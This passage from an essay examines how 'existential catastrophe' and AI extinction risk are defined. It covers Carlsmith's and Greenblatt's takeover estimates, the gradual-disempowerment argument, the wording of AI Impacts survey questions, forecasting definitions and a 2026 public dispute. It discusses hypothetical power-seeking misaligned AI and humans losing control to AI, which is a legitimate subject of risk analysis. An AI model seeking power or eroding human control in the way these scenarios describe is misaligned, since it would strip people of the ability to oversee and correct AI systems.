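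Greenblatt does not think the death toll should much affect what people do now, because humans would lose power and the long-term future would probably be much worse whether the chance of extinction given a takeover is 10% or 90%. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long term, but if the priority is people alive today, the difference between 10% and 90% could amount to billions of lives.

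### Disempowerment without a takeover

Carlsmith's estimate excludes disasters in which no misaligned AI seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose control in such a disaster, even if each AI did what its users asked.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers earn wages and spend them, so businesses produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI did nearly all the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, economies and governments would have less reason to serve people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

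Firms and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did not, so most would be under pressure to hand control to AI too. Governments might share out the profits from AI, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

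Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or land because AIs outbid them, and extinction becomes a serious possibility. In relative disempowerment, people may be as well off as today, or richer, but AIs direct a growing share of the economy until human wishes hardly affect it. Kulveit and colleagues describe even this as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

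Relative disempowerment would not count on an extinction-only definition. On a broad definition, whether it counts depends on what the AIs do. The paper describes a future in which vast computing facilities work on goals that mean nothing to humans, so the loss looks nearly total. If the same economy supported large numbers of AIs with good lives, the doubts about Carlsmith's sixth premise would apply here too.

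Carlsmith and Greaves both define an existential catastrophe as an event, which raises a separate question about whether a slow process can count. Some gradual scenarios do end in an event. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes an account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also allows for a critical event at the end, although it traces the danger to many AIs rather than to a single defining event. Relative disempowerment may never lead to a collapse.

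The slowness of disempowerment should not prevent it from counting as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that each year of drift makes recovery less likely and lowers the expected value of the future by 2% of what remains. No single year would be an existential catastrophe by any reasonable threshold, but more than half of the value would be gone after 35 years, and more than 90% after 114. It would be odd to deny that a catastrophe had happened just because it took a century. The simplest solution is to let "event" in the definition of existential catastrophe include a long process.

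In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a gradual loss of influence as existential only once it is permanent and people have no realistic way to regain what they lost. In their view, delegating decisions to AI is not enough while people can still replace the systems or change the rules. This agrees with Ord's view that a catastrophe happens at the point of no return. That point is harder to date when the loss is gradual, because people might pass it without noticing, perhaps while they were still holding elections and getting richer.

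Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down, and that they show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People might organize against AI, countries might take different paths, and fear of what was coming could itself cause major conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that competition would penalize it and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. Neither side can point to a close precedent, because no society has yet been able to do without human labour. Jedlička's objection concerns whether the loss of influence would happen and last, so someone could accept the objection and still agree that a permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe.

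Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the process early by tracking measures such as the share of GDP that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. These would measure how much influence people had lost, but not whether they could still regain it.

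## The case for speaking of extinction alone, and how statements and surveys are worded

If people gradually lost influence to AI, it would be hard to tell whether they could still regain it. Extinction is much easier to define, because it means no human is left alive. This is one reason to reserve "existential catastrophe" for extinction, even if a permanent loss of control would be just as bad.

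The restriction also fits ordinary English. "Existential" suggests a threat to existence, and people who live under a permanent dictatorship still exist. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection to the broader usage, but she thinks it shows only that the broader concept needs a different name. She keeps the word mainly because other writers already use it. One could also reply that the broader concept concerns the existence of a flourishing future.

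A more practical advantage is that people can describe extinction without judging how good or bad any future would be. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction in strictly biological terms, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. This makes a prediction of extinction harder to defend. People live in scattered places, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some way to kill everyone who was left. Someone who predicts only an "existential catastrophe" does not have to explain how that would happen.

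Greaves reports that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, such as in scientific settings that discourage value judgments. She would rather keep the value judgment in the definition and let scientists study particular events in neutral terms. For example, a political scientist could estimate how long an AI-enabled dictatorship would last without deciding how bad it would be.

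The public also understands "extinction" without an explanation. Someone told there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe will probably imagine everybody dying, and will misunderstand the forecast if the speaker mostly meant a future in which people survive without power.

### Can a contented world be a catastrophe?

Another objection, associated with Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, is that under a broad definition, a world in which everyone is content can count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes a civilization that stays on a plateau forever. Its people might be peaceful, healthy and happy, and never want to settle other planets or build more advanced technology.

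Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and this contented world would be worth 5, because it contains so few of the people who could have lived. That is a loss of 95%, so the world would count as an existential catastrophe even at Greaves's stricter threshold of 90%. Many people would find it absurd to put such a world in the same category as the death of everyone on Earth. They might also worry about what governments would do to prevent such a world.

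The result depends entirely on the figure of 5. Someone who thought the contented world was worth 80 could use the same formula and conclude that nothing catastrophic had happened. The objection therefore applies more to the view that a much larger population would make the future much better than to broad definitions in general. But public warnings rarely mention that view, and a listener who rejects it may not realize that the warning depends on it.

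Greaves replies that the reasons for caring about extinction are value judgments too, and that people dispute them. Some writers argue that humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be good overall. A neutral definition can settle whether extinction has happened, but not whether anyone should try to prevent it. Greaves suggests that people whose concern for animals makes them doubt that extinction would be bad could measure losses by the value of human lives alone, and would still have a term that covers permanent tyranny.

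People who disagree about values can still agree on which events count as existential catastrophes if the definition is descriptive, and then argue about how bad those events are. Under an evaluative definition, they agree that an existential catastrophe would be terrible but argue about which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear advantage either way. But a descriptive definition seems better for forecasting, because two probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same event.

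### What public statements mention

The best-known statement that mentions only extinction is a single sentence from May 2023. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside other large dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

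The Center said the statement established extinction from advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems. It did not explain in the press release why it chose "extinction" rather than "existential catastrophe". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed disempowerment, misinformation and malicious use as "immediate" risks, and spoke separately of a possible threat to human existence. By disempowerment he evidently meant something that AI was already causing, rather than a permanent loss of control.

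People with very different views could sign a short sentence about extinction, but they did not all read it literally. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, wrote a few days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was a serious risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Neither would be likely to kill everyone, so the comparison supports his reading.

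Later statements used other wording. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It listed disempowerment and the loss of freedom and control as concerns separately from extinction, so a reader who thought extinction far-fetched could still have a reason to sign.

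In 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Its text, reproduced in *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026), mentions neither extinction nor existential risk. The signatories warn that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and ask the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. That request makes sense whether or not a loss of control would kill anyone.

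### What AI researchers were asked

The most widely reported survey figures come from a question that combines extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. The first had 738 respondents and the second 2,778, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues.

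Every respondent to the surveys led by Katja Grace was supposed to get a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided a total probability of 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so in 2022 she added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and assigned each respondent one version at random.

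| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
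| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very large probabilities. For the question about AI advances with no deadline, the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a mean of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

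The third row of the table looks impossible, because extinction caused by humans failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that it arose because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

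This could happen because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, slightly more than half of those who received the control question answered at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader question, so the medians were 10% and 5%. The gap of four percentage points between those shares could be chance in samples of this size. But the same pattern appeared in both years, and mentioning a specific cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

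The wording of the general question also made a difference. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9%. The paired question averaged 16.2%, even though nearly everything it covered should also count as "extremely bad". The first figure may have been lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

### What the paired question leaves out

A researcher who answers 5% might mean a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 0.5% chance of that and a 4.5% chance that people survive but are disempowered. The survey question doesn't separate these two meanings. Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. At that ratio, an answer of 5% would include only about a 1% chance of extinction, but nobody knows whether the respondents would accept the ratio.

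The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" also leaves part of the definition to the respondent. The few million comfortable people in the opening case have lost power permanently, but some researchers would not call their situation severe. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore give different answers.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says she wanted to include scenarios that would effectively end humanity even if a few people survived. She acknowledges that this makes the share for literal extinction unclear, and suspects it is low. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

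That shortening happened anyway. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey paper had encouraged this reading by presenting these results under a heading that asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Scientific American interviewed critics who had broader complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were asked from the perspective of people who fear AI doom. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences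 on AI ethics.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take the danger seriously. AI Impacts also checked whether worried researchers had distorted the result by responding more often. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence against that kind of bias, but it strengthens van Erven's complaint, because people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have a particular mechanism in mind or to have decided which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction.

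Other researchers have since borrowed the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event, asked before it started, gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%, though the paper labels the figure "existential risk". The audience had chosen to attend, and the organizers had added a condition that AI development would continue unimpeded, so the figure is weak evidence of what experts think.

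### Forecasts of measurable outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has tried to define outcomes that one could check. In a 2022 tournament it counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and asked separately about disasters that would kill more than a tenth of the population within five years. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median probabilities that AI would cause extinction by 2100:

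- 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction
- 3% among AI experts
- 4.75% among specialists in existential risk

The difference between the AI experts' 3% and the 5% in the AI Impacts survey does not measure the chance of disempowerment, because the respondents were different people and most of those in the survey were asked a question with no deadline or a later one.

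The format of a question can also affect answers far more than the definition does. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than other participants'. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey, because only one experiment has found the effect. It also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social impact give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

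In a later project, the institute extended its definition of existential catastrophe to include an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy or population stays below a fixed level for an extremely long time. It asked separately about large falls in population and in human wellbeing. These outcomes are measurable, but a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of AIs might not meet any of the criteria, because humans can lose control without the population or the economy shrinking.

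Some political outcomes are measurable too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The institute can check this forecast against a published index of democracy, but the index cannot show whether the change is permanent.

Precise wording is of little use if later writers relabel the estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 5% chance of "human extinction (or almost extinction)" by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. It then presents Ord's one-in-six estimate as another probability of extinction, although Ord's figure also covers collapse and lock-in. Some of the difference between 5% and one in six may therefore come from his broader definition rather than greater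 pessimism.

### The dispute of September 2026

These ambiguities reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as replying, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. The phrase "all humans" leaves little room for survivors, so his figure is one of the few that clearly refer to extinction.

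Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning in a personal post. In the version Revkin reproduces, he said AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and later referred to "extinction-level bad outcomes". Marks did not say what those other outcomes were or give a probability.

News reports put figures for different outcomes side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Another Axios article, Scribner's (2026) *Here's how AI could kill us all*, did note that "doom" means extinction to some people and includes collapse or loss of control for others.

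Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, was more careful. He expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and said that "most people could die" if that happened. He thus treated the loss of control and the deaths as separate predictions, and his wording allowed for survivors.

Speaking only of extinction makes a warning clear but also easier to dismiss. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. The AI researcher Gary Marcus responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), telling readers not to worry about that scenario. Marcus thinks AI poses many real risks and that the focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Even if he is right not to worry about extinction by 2030, a permanent loss of control could still be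 likely, and a listener who had heard only about extinction might not consider it.

Marks's phrase avoids this problem, but Benthall (2026) responds to it in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* by asking what else is as bad as extinction. On a value-based definition, a permanent tyranny could be, but for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, comfortable disempowerment would be far less bad.

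Benthall also gives a practical reason to separate the outcomes. He treats a risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. An engineered virus that could cause extinction exposes all future human lives, and estimating the danger requires knowledge of biology and public health. Domination by AI is a different kind of loss, and to estimate that danger he would look at how people have dominated one another in the past and whether humans could cut off the energy and components that AI systems need. A single probability for "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" combines these two estimates.

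In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says at the start that he uses "x-risk", a common abbreviation of "existential risk", only for the risk that AI kills everyone. He can then calculate that reducing the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive. The same calculation would not work for permanent disempowerment, because a takeover might kill half the population or nobody.
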